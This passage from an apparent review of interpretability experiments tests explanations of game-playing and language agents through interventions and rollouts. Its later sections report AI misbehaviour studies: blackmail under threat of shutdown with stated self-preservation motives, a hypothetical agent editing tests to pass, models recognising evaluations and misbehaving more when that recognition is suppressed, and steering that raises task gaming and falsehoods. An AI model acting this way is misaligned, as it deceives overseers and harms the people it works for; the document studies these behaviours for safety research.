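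Such a change is semantics-preserving if it preserves whatever the claim is about. Mirroring the Breakout screen, for example, preserves the tunnel and its relation to the ball and the paddle. A "fat-hand" intervention, a term from causal modeling, changes other relevant things along with the intended one. Their example is teleporting the agent to a new position. In a maze with enemies, this would also change how far away each enemy is and which passages lie ahead, so a change in behavior could have any of several causes. Whether an intervention is fat-hand therefore depends on the claim. Moving an enemy closer is a good way to test whether the agent reacts to enemies at short range, but it would spoil a test of whether the agent follows a memorized route.

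Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, formed by watching saliency maps of agents they had trained on Breakout and the maze game Amidar. Only one of the three tests measured behavior.

To test the tunnel claim, they slid the wall of bricks sideways. If the map lit up because the agent recognized tunnels, the bright region should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, it grew fainter when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the pattern. This counts against using the map as evidence of a general tunnel detector. But they measured only saliency, so the agent may still aim at tunnels, at least in the places where it usually digs them. Testing this would have required letting the agent play on from the altered states and recording where it sent the ball.

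The claim about Amidar concerned the score display, which was often as salient as the agent's own figure. Amidar is deterministic, so a given score could indicate how far along its usual route the agent is. In four separate conditions, the researchers periodically reset the displayed score to zero, replaced it with random values, froze it, or counted it down from 3,000. This time they let the agent play, and recorded the reward and the saliency of the display over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 samples. Reward differed from normal in all four conditions, usually because the agent died early, and it fell most when the displayed numbers came out of order. The saliency of the display hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 across the four conditions, and only one correlation was statistically significant.

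The map failed to track behavior, but the rollouts give some support to half of the claim. A number that plays no part in the game's rules affected how well the agent played, so the agent must have been using it somehow. Total reward can't show whether the agent used the number to guide its route or was simply confused. If the number was a guide, the agent should make particular wrong turns, such as a move from an earlier part of the route when the display shows an earlier score.

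The last claim was that the agent recognizes nearby enemies and so avoids them. Atrey and colleagues compared each enemy's distance from the player with its saliency over 1,000 frames of one episode, and they report no correlation. That slightly overstates the result, because two of the five enemies had weak but statistically significant correlations (0.119 and −0.275). When the researchers moved the enemies in the game, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero. Distance evidently has little effect on saliency. But nobody measured whether the agent avoids enemies, and an agent could avoid them very well even if its saliency map didn't reflect their distance.

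### Easier games and lower scores

Toybox covers only a few games because someone has to rewrite each one. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the original games and overwrites their memory while they run. The experimenter has to choose carefully where to write, as when attaching a hook to a network. For example, Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, but writing to only one of them moves the paddle, because the game overwrites the other at the next step.

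The collection began with 50 variations on 16 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, expanded it to more than 224 variations on over 33 games and scored agents on 32 of the variations, in 17 games. Many of the variations make the game easier, which is useful because a lower score on a harder game may only mean that the game is harder.

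The table shows scores on the original game and on the variation for agents trained with three methods. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the scores, which reduces the influence of unusually good or bad runs.

| Game and variation | PPO | MDQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 20 → −16 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 34 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
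| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 13,588 → 81 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 391 → 413 | 284 → 261 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 284 → 15 | 303 → 76 |
| StarGunner, flyers held still | 29,288 → 4,244 | 63,181 → 190,569 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Pong gives the clearest result. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good cue to the ball's height. This cue disappears when the opponent stands still, and two of the three agents in the table went from winning easily to losing badly. Saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so anyone looking at them would have assumed that the agent was tracking the ball. Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents on the variation. These scored 18.1, so the variation is playable. Agents trained on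 the original game scored 16.0 there and −12.6 on the variation. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) adds some internal evidence by describing a Pong network, trained to keep few connections, that retained strong ones to the opponent's position.

IMPALA lost only three points, so not every Pong agent learns the shortcut. Even for PPO, the score doesn't show where the paddle goes. If the agent follows its opponent, its paddle should end up at roughly the same height as the opponent's. Holding the opponent's paddle at several heights and measuring the position of the agent's would test that directly.

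Kangaroo is harder to interpret. The player is a mother kangaroo who must reach her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. With the monkeys and coconuts gone, she can simply walk there, and in the 2024 study human scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200 while PPO's fell from 1,838 to 0. New PPO agents trained on the variation also scored 0, so the original agent's failure can't be attributed simply to the unfamiliar scene. Punching monkeys earns points, so removing them probably took away the only source of reward the agents knew how to find. The result does count against the claim that the original agent was trying to rescue the joey, since nothing stood in its way any longer.

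In Breakout, a red paddle and ball ruined all three agents' scores, but we can learn almost nothing about their strategies from this, because an agent that can't find the ball can't dig a tunnel or carry out any other strategy. Red bricks made little difference to PPO, so that agent apparently doesn't depend on the colors of the wall. Whether it aims at tunnels is still an open question, as it was after Atrey and colleagues' work.

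Blüml and colleagues separated failures of perception from failures of strategy by testing agents that receive representations of the game's objects instead of the raw screen. Color changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores a lot. The best of them, which use decision trees, lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of 15 games.

To show that the variations are easy, the researchers tested about 130 people on 15 games and one variation of each. People scored higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. The comparison favors the humans somewhat, because everyone played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice on the original. They could also keep learning during the final 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were fixed. These differences don't undermine the main point that the variations are no harder for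 a person.

HackAtari tests an agent's behavior without altering its network, so it can refute an explanation such as "the agent tracks the ball" but cannot identify the computation the agent uses instead. Identifying that computation requires altering the network and letting the agent play.

### Blinding an agent to one hazard

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, tested explanations of an agent that plays CoinRun, the platform game that Yao and colleagues later used for their world models. The player runs and jumps to a coin at the end of the level while avoiding buzzsaws and enemies. In one layer of the agent's network, the researchers found directions in the activations that seemed to detect particular objects. They used attribution, a method related to saliency maps, to estimate how much each activation raises or lowers the network's prediction of success.

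To test two of these directions, they edited the network's weights so that the next layer could no longer receive them. If $v$ is the direction, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes the part of any activation that lies along $v$ and keeps the rest. Multiplying the next layer's weights by $P$ builds this removal into the network, so it applies at every step of every game. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by what the agent had hit.

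| Model | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Sorting the failures by cause distinguishes blindness to buzzsaws from general damage to the agent. Removing the buzzsaw direction made collisions with buzzsaws more than 30 times as frequent, while other kinds of failure stayed about as frequent as before. The study has no random-direction control, but each edit serves as a control for the other because both remove one direction at the same place in the network.

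Hilton and colleagues report that their edits had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but this is doubtful for the enemy edit. After that edit, the agent collided with right-moving enemies in 97 of 10,000 levels, up from 12, an increase far too large to be chance. The researchers point out that enemies can turn around, so an agent may fail to see a left-moving enemy and hit it after it has turned. That could well be the reason, but the edit may also have made the agent worse at detecting enemies in general.

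The last row of the table gives the effect that complete blindness would have. Removing the direction produces about 39% of that effect. Repeating the procedure raised this to roughly 50% at most without harming other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Mini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about cheese in their mazes, also by comparing an internal edit with a change to the real object.

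The coin would have been a harder case because in these levels it always comes at the end, next to a long wall. In the analysis by Hilton and colleagues, the coin raises the network's prediction of success, which fits the explanation that the agent wants the coin. But they explain that the network could produce the same outputs with different attributions. If the prediction ought to rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. When they moved the coin, CoinRun agents trained with it at the end of the level still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end.

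Hilton and colleagues also found an internal error that didn't change the agent's behavior. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background briefly registered as a coin, and the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. If they had looked only at activations and predictions, they might have thought the error was important.

### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

Removing a direction can show that an agent needs some information. A more demanding test is to write new information into the network and see whether the agent acts on it competently. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The agent is model-free,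 meaning that its designers gave it no simulator of the game for trying out moves, and the study examined whether it had learned to plan anyway.

The network has three layers, each with a grid of activations that lines up with the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at each square to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both kinds of probe could also predict "never". Neither direction is visible on the board, since both depend on what the agent does later. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board, and their predictions for neighboring squares tended to form paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, these paths became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still computing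 them.

This is evidence that a plan is present. To test whether the agent uses it, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They then steered the agent by adding the probe's vector for a chosen answer to the activations at particular squares.

The researchers added the vector for "never" on the short route at every step. They added the vector for the direction leading into the long route at its start, and stopped adding it once the agent had made that move. The two routes were for the agent in one set of levels and for a box in the other. A trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors from untrained, randomly initialized probes at the same squares, scaled to a similar length.

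| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained / random probe | Box's route, trained / random probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

An edit counted as a success here only if the agent then finished the puzzle by a route it wouldn't normally take. Mistakes in the puzzle can be permanent, so an edit that merely damaged the agent would not count.

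Still, random vectors sent the agent the long way in about three trials out of ten, and this rate varied widely between random probes (a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points over five probes). Perhaps almost anything unusual on the squares of the short route can make the agent less likely to use them. The trained vectors had that advantage too, so the gap between the two columns is the fair measure of what their content adds. The gap is 60 to 71 points for the agent's own route. For a box's route, it's only 25 points at the first layer but 76 at the third.

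Each set of 200 levels also contained only 25 distinct designs, each in eight versions made by rotating and reflecting it. The network doesn't automatically treat a rotated board as the same board, so the extra versions add some evidence, but less than 175 new designs would have.

A skeptic could also argue that the "never" vector acts as a wall. The edit would then change the agent's representation of the board instead of its plan, and the agent would go around the square as it would any obstacle. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the whole decoded path shifts to the long route after an edit. This fits their account, but a virtual wall would probably have the same effect. The directional vector is harder to explain this way. Both explanations also require the network to work out a new route, which is much of what people mean by planning.

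The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a decoded path runs into a problem and the network replaces it with a better one. During training, the decoded plans became accurate around the time the agent began to benefit from extra thinking steps, which is suggestive but only a correlation.

### Few Atari agents have had the same treatment

CoinRun and Sokoban are not Atari games, and little recent work edits the internals of Atari agents and then counts results over full games. Yao and colleagues describe existing Atari probing as a test of what internal states encode. *ReShap* (2026), which covers two Atari games, builds simpler substitute policies from feature importances and asks people how clear they find these policies. It also compares the substitutes' scores with those of the original agents, but a substitute can score well without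 working the way the original does.

One exception is *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which removed neurons from six Pong agents and had them play 100 evaluation games. In some of these agents, only a handful of neurons in one layer were ever active. Removing all the active ones reduced the score to −21, the worst possible result, no matter how many there were. The study's conclusion that these neurons carry everything the agent needs from that layer is true almost by definition, because silencing every active neuron in a layer leaves no signal to pass to the next. Learning what any of the neurons contributes would require removing them one at a time and looking at how the agent loses.

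Two studies of other games come closer to that, using agents designed with a layer of separate "concepts" in the network. *Prism* (2026) tested a board-game agent. Swapping the concept assigned to a position for another changed the agent's next move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. The researchers then removed one concept at a time and let the agent play. Removing the most common concept, active in 33.0% of positions, lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points, while removing another, active in only 15.4%, lowered it by 48.2 points. Ranking these two concepts by how often they were active would therefore have put them in the wrong order of importance to winning.

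*Escaping Local Views* (2026) ran a similar test on a team of agents in the strategy game StarCraft. One agent had a concept that appeared to track a particular enemy. Its activation fell as the enemy moved away, recovered when the enemy came close again, and dropped sharply when the enemy died. The unaltered team won every game, but it won only one game in ten with the concept forced off and two in ten with it forced on. Ten games per setting are enough to show that the concept matters, but they don't show that it tracks the enemy, since the results would be much the same if it tracked something else the team needs.

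## Testing explanations of language agents over many turns

A language agent writes much of its next input itself, whereas a video game player only influences the next frame through its moves. The agent's reasoning, actions and tool results all become part of the context used as input to later forward passes, so a remark at step 3 can still affect what the agent does at step 30.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this influence can be within a single long answer. They trained the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct factual claims that a probe had flagged as probably false, and the full procedure reduced false claims by 58%. Of those 58 points, 13 came from the corrections themselves and 10 from the model making fewer errors after training. The other 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text, which made the model less likely to write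 further false claims.

The effect of an edit to the activations can persist in the same way. If steering leads an agent to write "the tests are unreliable", that sentence stays in the context after the steering stops. The effect can also persist through the cache, which stores activations from earlier tokens for the model to use when processing later ones. A researcher can separate the effect of the text from that of the cache by switching off the steering and recomputing the cache from the text alone. Any remaining effect then comes from the text or from changes the agent has already made to its environment.

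Language models also usually pick each token at random from their predicted probabilities. One different word can lead to a different query, which returns different results, and after a few steps two runs of the same agent may have little in common. Comparing one run with an edit to one run without it therefore gives very little evidence about the edit's effect.

### Branching from a saved prefix

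A language agent is much easier to restart partway through a task than a robot arm. An ordinary language model keeps no memory apart from its context, so a researcher can recompute its activations at any step from the transcript. She can save the transcript up to step $t$, restore the environment to the same point, and start many continuations from there. They share their first $t$ steps, so differences between them must arise later. This works well with simulated apps, which can be reset, but badly with live websites or emails that have already been sent.

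In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 1,864 recorded runs of two agents, built on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on three sets of tasks. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate simulated apps. In ALFWorld, it does household chores in a world described in text, and in WebShop, it buys a product from a simulated store. The researchers went back to every step except the last in each run, inserted a message into the agent's context, and let the agent continue to the end.

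They did this separately with four kinds of message. One was the agent's own reflection on its progress. Another was a critique from a model that had checked the work in a copy of the environment, and another a next action chosen by a stronger model. The last was advice based on mistakes the agent had made on other tasks. This gave about 82,000 continuations, or about 11 steps per run for each kind of message. If $S(\tau)$ is the score of the original run $\tau$, and $\tau^{m,t}$ is the run that results from inserting message $m$ after step $t$, the change in score is

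$$\Delta_m(\tau,t) = S(\tau^{m,t}) - S(\tau).$$

Li and colleagues call the collection of these values the stepwise outcome table. They intervene only with messages, not on activations. They test claims about uncertainty signals, which they computed from the model's output probabilities, so the study provides no evidence about circuits inside the network. But the same design would work for a claim about activations if the message were replaced with an edit to the activations.

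### Knowing that a run will fail, and knowing where to help

The researchers computed 14 uncertainty signals at every step. A natural assumption is that a signal that detects failing runs will also be high at the steps where the agent needs help. On AppWorld, a classifier that used all 14 signals detected failed runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. (The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

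The signals were much worse at locating the steps where a message helped. Within each failed run, the researchers ranked the steps by a signal and by the measured change in score, then correlated the two rankings. For advice based on past mistakes, the best signal was P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own step was correct. Its median correlation was only 0.15 for both agents. P(True) was one of the worst signals for detecting failed runs with Gemma, and it did worse than chance with Qwen (AUROC 0.44). Across all the signals, accuracy at detecting failure was unrelated to accuracy at locating useful steps for Gemma (rank correlation −0.12) and somewhat negatively related for Qwen (−0.41).

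Some of this weakness may come from noise in the table. The table holds only one continuation for each step and kind of message, and on AppWorld the task score is either 0 or 1. If a message raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%, a single continuation will often miss the improvement, so even a perfect signal would correlate poorly with the measured changes. Noise may also help explain why the best steps differed so much across the four kinds of message, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.19. But it can't explain why the best detectors of failure were not the best locators, since all the signals were compared with the same noisy outcomes.

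Finding the agent's mistake didn't show when to send a message either. In runs that a message could rescue, the first step a judge marked as wrong was typically in the last third, but messages helped most in the middle. Messages also helped less after steps judged wrong than after steps judged correct. One possible reason is that a message after the mistake has to get the agent to undo it, whereas an earlier one can prevent it. Even a monitor such as MIND, which caught nearly all of a robot policy's failures from its internal features, may therefore not show when to step in.

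### What a rerun does on its own

The change in score is biased by how the original run ended, because a failed run that scored 0 can only improve and a successful one can only get worse. Suppose an agent solves a task in half of its attempts. If a researcher restarts a failed run near the beginning with a useless message, the agent will still succeed about half the time.

Li and colleagues controlled for this by also rewinding each run to the same step and continuing without a message. Subtracting that result removes the original score from the comparison:

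$$\big[S(\tau^{m,t}) - S(\tau)\big] - \big[S(\tau^{\varnothing,t}) - S(\tau)\big] = S(\tau^{m,t}) - S(\tau^{\varnothing,t}),$$

where $\tau^{\varnothing,t}$ is the run without a message. This is the language-agent version of the unedited branch that Yao and colleagues used for world models.

The control made a large difference to some results. The researchers trained a monitor, VoS, to predict from the uncertainty signals where a message would help. It raised scores by an average of 7.8 points across all twelve combinations of agent, task set and mode of use. When it was used on completed ALFWorld runs to choose a step to return to, success rose by 10.7 points for Gemma and 25.9 for Qwen. After subtracting the effect of rewinding, the gains were 5.0 and 17.3 points, so more than half of Gemma's improvement came from trying again.

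The rewinds had this effect even though both agents ran at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, so in principle the continuation should have been identical to the original. Tiny rounding differences between runs on the same hardware probably caused the divergence, since one changed token is enough to change what an agent does next. A researcher who edits activations at temperature 0 and attributes every later difference to her edit could make the same mistake.

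Messages also do harm. On successful AppWorld runs, a message at a random step lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of message. A test that used only failed runs would have missed this harm.

### Which sentences in the reasoning matter

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can use branching to test whether this text explains the action. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence, let the model write something else, and compare the outcomes with those of continuations that keep the sentence. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used this method on two reasoning models and found that sentences setting out a plan or dealing with uncertainty influenced the answer more than sentences containing a calculation or a recalled fact.

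Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, define the importance of a sentence $S_i$ as

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\big].$$

Here $p(A \mid S_i)$ is the distribution of outcomes with the sentence in place, $T_i$ is the sentence the model writes instead, and $\not\approx$ means the two sentences differ in meaning. In practice, the researchers keep the half of the replacements least similar to the original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

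Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. It could fix the code or cheat by editing the test. In one run, it wrote "Maybe the test is out of date" and then edited the test. A researcher runs 100 continuations with that sentence and 100 in which the model writes a new sentence in its place. From the second group, the researcher keeps the 50 whose new sentence is least similar to the original.

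| Continuations | Edited the test | Fixed the code |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept (100) | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| Different sentence in its place (50) | 27 (54%) | 23 (46%) |
| Of these, idea came back later (30) | 21 (70%) | 9 (30%) |
| Of these, idea never came back (20) | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) |

By the formula, the sentence has an importance of

$$0.54 \ln\frac{0.54}{0.60} + 0.46 \ln\frac{0.46}{0.40} \approx 0.007,$$

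which is next to nothing. But in 30 of the 50 continuations, the agent came up with the same idea a few sentences later. If the researcher counts only the 20 in which it never did, the figure rises to about 0.18.

Macar and colleagues call this stricter measure counterfactual++ importance. They also count how many times they must resample before an idea stops reappearing, which they call its resilience. The stricter measure has a weakness, because it selects runs by what happened after the intervention. In the example, the 20 runs in which the agent never doubted the test may be those in which it found the bug right away. If so, those runs would have ended with a fix anyway, and the idea would look more important than it is.

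### Blackmail and the stated wish to survive

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a well-known test scenario in which a model with access to a company's email learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Anthropic, whose researchers published the scenario, has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behavior. The models' reasoning often includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like clear statements of motive.

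The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Removing them hardly changed the outcome (counterfactual++ importance of roughly 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that laid out a plan mattered more. This difference appeared only after the researchers stopped removed ideas from coming back; the simpler measure had given all kinds of sentence about the same importance.

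This is good evidence that the model's decision doesn't depend on writing such a sentence, but much weaker evidence that self-preservation plays no part in the decision. The emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt whatever the model writes, and the network can respond to them without putting the motive into words. Testing whether self-preservation plays a part would mean removing the threat of shutdown from the scenario, or finding and editing whatever represents that threat in the activations.

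The researchers also tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences into the agent's reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had little effect, as did sentences taken from other models or from other runs of the same model. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled from the model at the insertion point until it produced a sentence with the target meaning, and for some targets blackmail disappeared. The model may ignore or correct text that doesn't fit what came before. Activations copied from another context could fail for a similar reason, so a weak effect from an unnatural edit is not strong evidence that the content is unimportant. The comparison may also unfairly favor sampled sentences, since one that expresses doubt may already contain a decision to back out.

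Researchers can also deliberately move text between contexts, much as activation patching moves activations. Macar and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions along with a hint that favored a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they pasted the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The more of the reasoning they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. So part of the hint's influence passes through the text even though no single sentence reveals it, and someone looking for one decisive step would have missed it.

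### Steering the activations of household agents

Unlike these experiments, steering alters the network itself. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested steering over whole tasks in ALFWorld and three other text environments. They recorded activations from earlier successful and failed runs and stored the differences. Where an agent had no successful runs on a task, they compared its useful steps with its repeated or invalid ones. For each new task, their method looks up the most similar old tasks, combines their stored differences into a vector, and adds it to the activations at every token the agent generates.

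These are the results for the model Qwen3-8B. The ALFWorld figures are success rates in percent, and the others are average rewards.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.6 | 46.3 | 25.0 | 11.7 |
| Fixed vector, CAA | 47.0 | 20.7 | 9.2 | 14.3 |
| Fixed vector, Mass-Mean | 49.3 | 44.3 | 25.3 | 8.7 |
| Vector chosen for each task | 56.7 | 48.2 | 26.1 | 14.3 |
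| Written instructions, no steering | 62.7 | 48.9 | 29.6 | 10.4 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their vectors carry procedural skills, and that fixed vectors do worse because an average over the whole dataset can't capture the steps of a particular task. The gain in ALFWorld is large, at 17 percentage points. But both fixed vectors are averages over the dataset, and in WebShop one cut the reward by more than half while the other barely changed it. Being fixed can't explain that difference, which may come from the strength of the steering.

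The comparison also includes no random vector and no vector from unrelated tasks. A vector that only discourages the agent from repeating itself could improve success without containing any skill, especially since some vectors come from comparing useful steps with repeated ones. Using vectors from the least similar old tasks would test this. If success in ALFWorld stayed near 57%, the benefit would depend little on the particular task.

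### First decisions and whole conversations

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares several steering methods on tasks that include decisions about tools. An agent should call a tool if it has the right one and all the necessary information, ask for any information that is missing, and say so if no suitable tool exists. The researchers built steering directions from 8,100 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one shows the intended decision.

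The agents received three scores. The first-decision score covers 600 requests, 200 for each kind of decision. The follow-up score covers the 400 requests on which the agent should ask or decline. A scripted second turn supplies the missing information or tool, and the score counts the cases in which the agent got both turns right. The last score comes from a separate set of 600 longer conversations in which the tools really run and their results affect what happens next. The agent must get everything right in these conversations, with the same steering vector on throughout.

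| Model and method | First decision | Follow-up | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no steering | 32.0% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, written instruction | 40.5% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, PCA direction | 42.0% | 16.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no steering | 25.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written instruction | 41.0% | 20.8% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, linear-probe direction | 25.8% | 1.8% | 7.0% |

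Cai and colleagues point out that on Qwen, the PCA direction (the direction in which the recorded activations vary most) scored slightly higher than a written instruction on the first decision but much lower on the follow-up. They see this as a difference that a first-turn test would miss. They may be right, but the two scores cover different requests. The first score includes the 200 requests on which the agent should call a tool at once, and the second leaves them out. The PCA direction could have gained its lead on those 200 and already been behind on the others at the first turn.

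Steering Llama along the linear probe's direction barely changed the number of correct first decisions, from 154 to 155 out of 600, but it raised the number of complete successes in the longer conversations from 18 to 42. Testing only first decisions would have missed this effect. The written instruction led to far more correct first decisions but only 28 complete successes. The longer conversations come from a different dataset, so the difference between the two tests isn't due to length alone.

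Even the best of these scores is low, partly because the models do badly even without steering. Constant steering may also lower the scores. In a conversation with one missing detail, steering the model toward asking questions is right at one turn but wrong at most others.

The benchmark has no random-direction control, so it can show which method works best but not how much of an improvement depends on a direction's content. Its results also give another reason to be cautious about probes. In Qwen3-8B, 650 of 1,152 attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) perfectly distinguished prompts that asked for a fixed closing sentence from prompts that didn't. Steering some of the heads that did best on this test never produced the sentence.

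### The same vector in a chat and in an agent

Researchers usually choose the strength of a steering vector in short chats and then use it in agents. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether its effect carries over. The chat and agent versions of each prompt contained the same instruction, but the agent version added a tool-using format with dummy tools that always returned the same results. A common way to compare the two is the ratio

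$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{agent}}}{\Delta_{\text{chat}}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in behavior that steering causes. If $T$ is above 1, the agent seems more sensitive than the chat model.

Pinto varied the steering strength and found that $T$ crossed 1 in all five cases that could be scored. For one vector in Qwen2.5-7B, $T$ ranged from about 10 down to 0.84. The response to steering follows an S-shaped curve, and for this vector the curve's midpoint was at a strength of 20.6 in the agent and 33.0 in chat. At a low strength, the agent already responds while the chat model hardly does, so $T$ is large. At a high strength, both are near their maximum and $T$ is close to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the midpoint was instead higher in the agent, at 5.9 compared with 4.8 in chat. Testing at a single strength can therefore make the same vector look stronger or weaker in an agent than in chat.

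Too much steering caused a different problem in one case with the model OLMo-2-7B. The agent's measured response rose to 0.995 at strength 30, then fell to about zero at 43 because its output had become incoherent. The agent's midpoint was 20 units above the chat model's on the fitted curve, but 3.6 units below it in the raw data. Pinto excluded this case, though it would have been the largest positive shift in the study.

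### Steering Claude in simulated misconduct tests

The most consequential experiments of this kind concern harmful behavior. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, addresses the worry that the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognized them as tests. In 100 simulated scenarios where the model could have done something unethical, such as deleting evidence, it never did, but in over 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

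The researchers looked for directions that seemed to represent this recognition. Some were SAE features, such as one for "fake or suspicious content", and others came from pairs of contrasting sentences. They suppressed one direction at a time, and each time the model mentioned testing less often. Misconduct stayed at zero for some directions, rose to between 1% and 5% for many of the others, and reached 8–9% at most. The older model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

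As a control, they steered along ten random SAE features with vectors of the same length. Mentions of testing fell less, and misconduct stayed at zero. This counts against the idea that any strong steering makes the model misbehave, though it may do so in other models. *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) found that steering in random directions alone raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and prompt.

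The control could still be a closer match, because a random feature might be about cooking or French grammar and have little to do with the scenario. Features that are active in these scenarios but unrelated to testing would make a stricter comparison. Anthropic also acknowledges that a direction could combine recognition of tests with ethical behavior, although the sentence pairs didn't mention good or bad conduct.

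Steering also showed signs of side effects. In one transcript, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that such silence is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. The researchers suggest that steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may have impaired its reasoning. Applying the same steering on harmless tasks that require careful judgment would help distinguish these effects from a change in the model's beliefs about its situation.

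The effect also depended on the scenario. In 50 tests of whether the model would sabotage research, suppression raised misconduct from zero to one or a few cases. In tests involving financial crime, misconduct stayed at zero. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to suppression, and in some conditions it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

In a further experiment, another model simulated the user and the environment over many turns, starting from 50 prompts. Suppressing some of the directions increased concerning behavior far more than random features did. The steered model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. This experiment is closer to a true rollout, but its results depend on a model's judgment of the transcripts, which is harder to verify than a deleted file.

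Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered the same model with vectors for 171 emotion concepts, which they derived from stories about characters who felt each emotion. They report that these representations affect how often the model resorts to blackmail and games its tasks to get a good score. They also found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, with no sign of a lasting mood stored in the activations. Holding "desperate" at a high level for an entire task would therefore put the model in a state it may never enter on its own.

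Researchers outside Anthropic have tried similar experiments on open models. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector that pushes Qwen3.6-27B toward the idea that its answers will be graded automatically. The vector changed how often the model took violent actions, stated falsehoods and gamed tasks. The post includes a random vector of the same length as a control.

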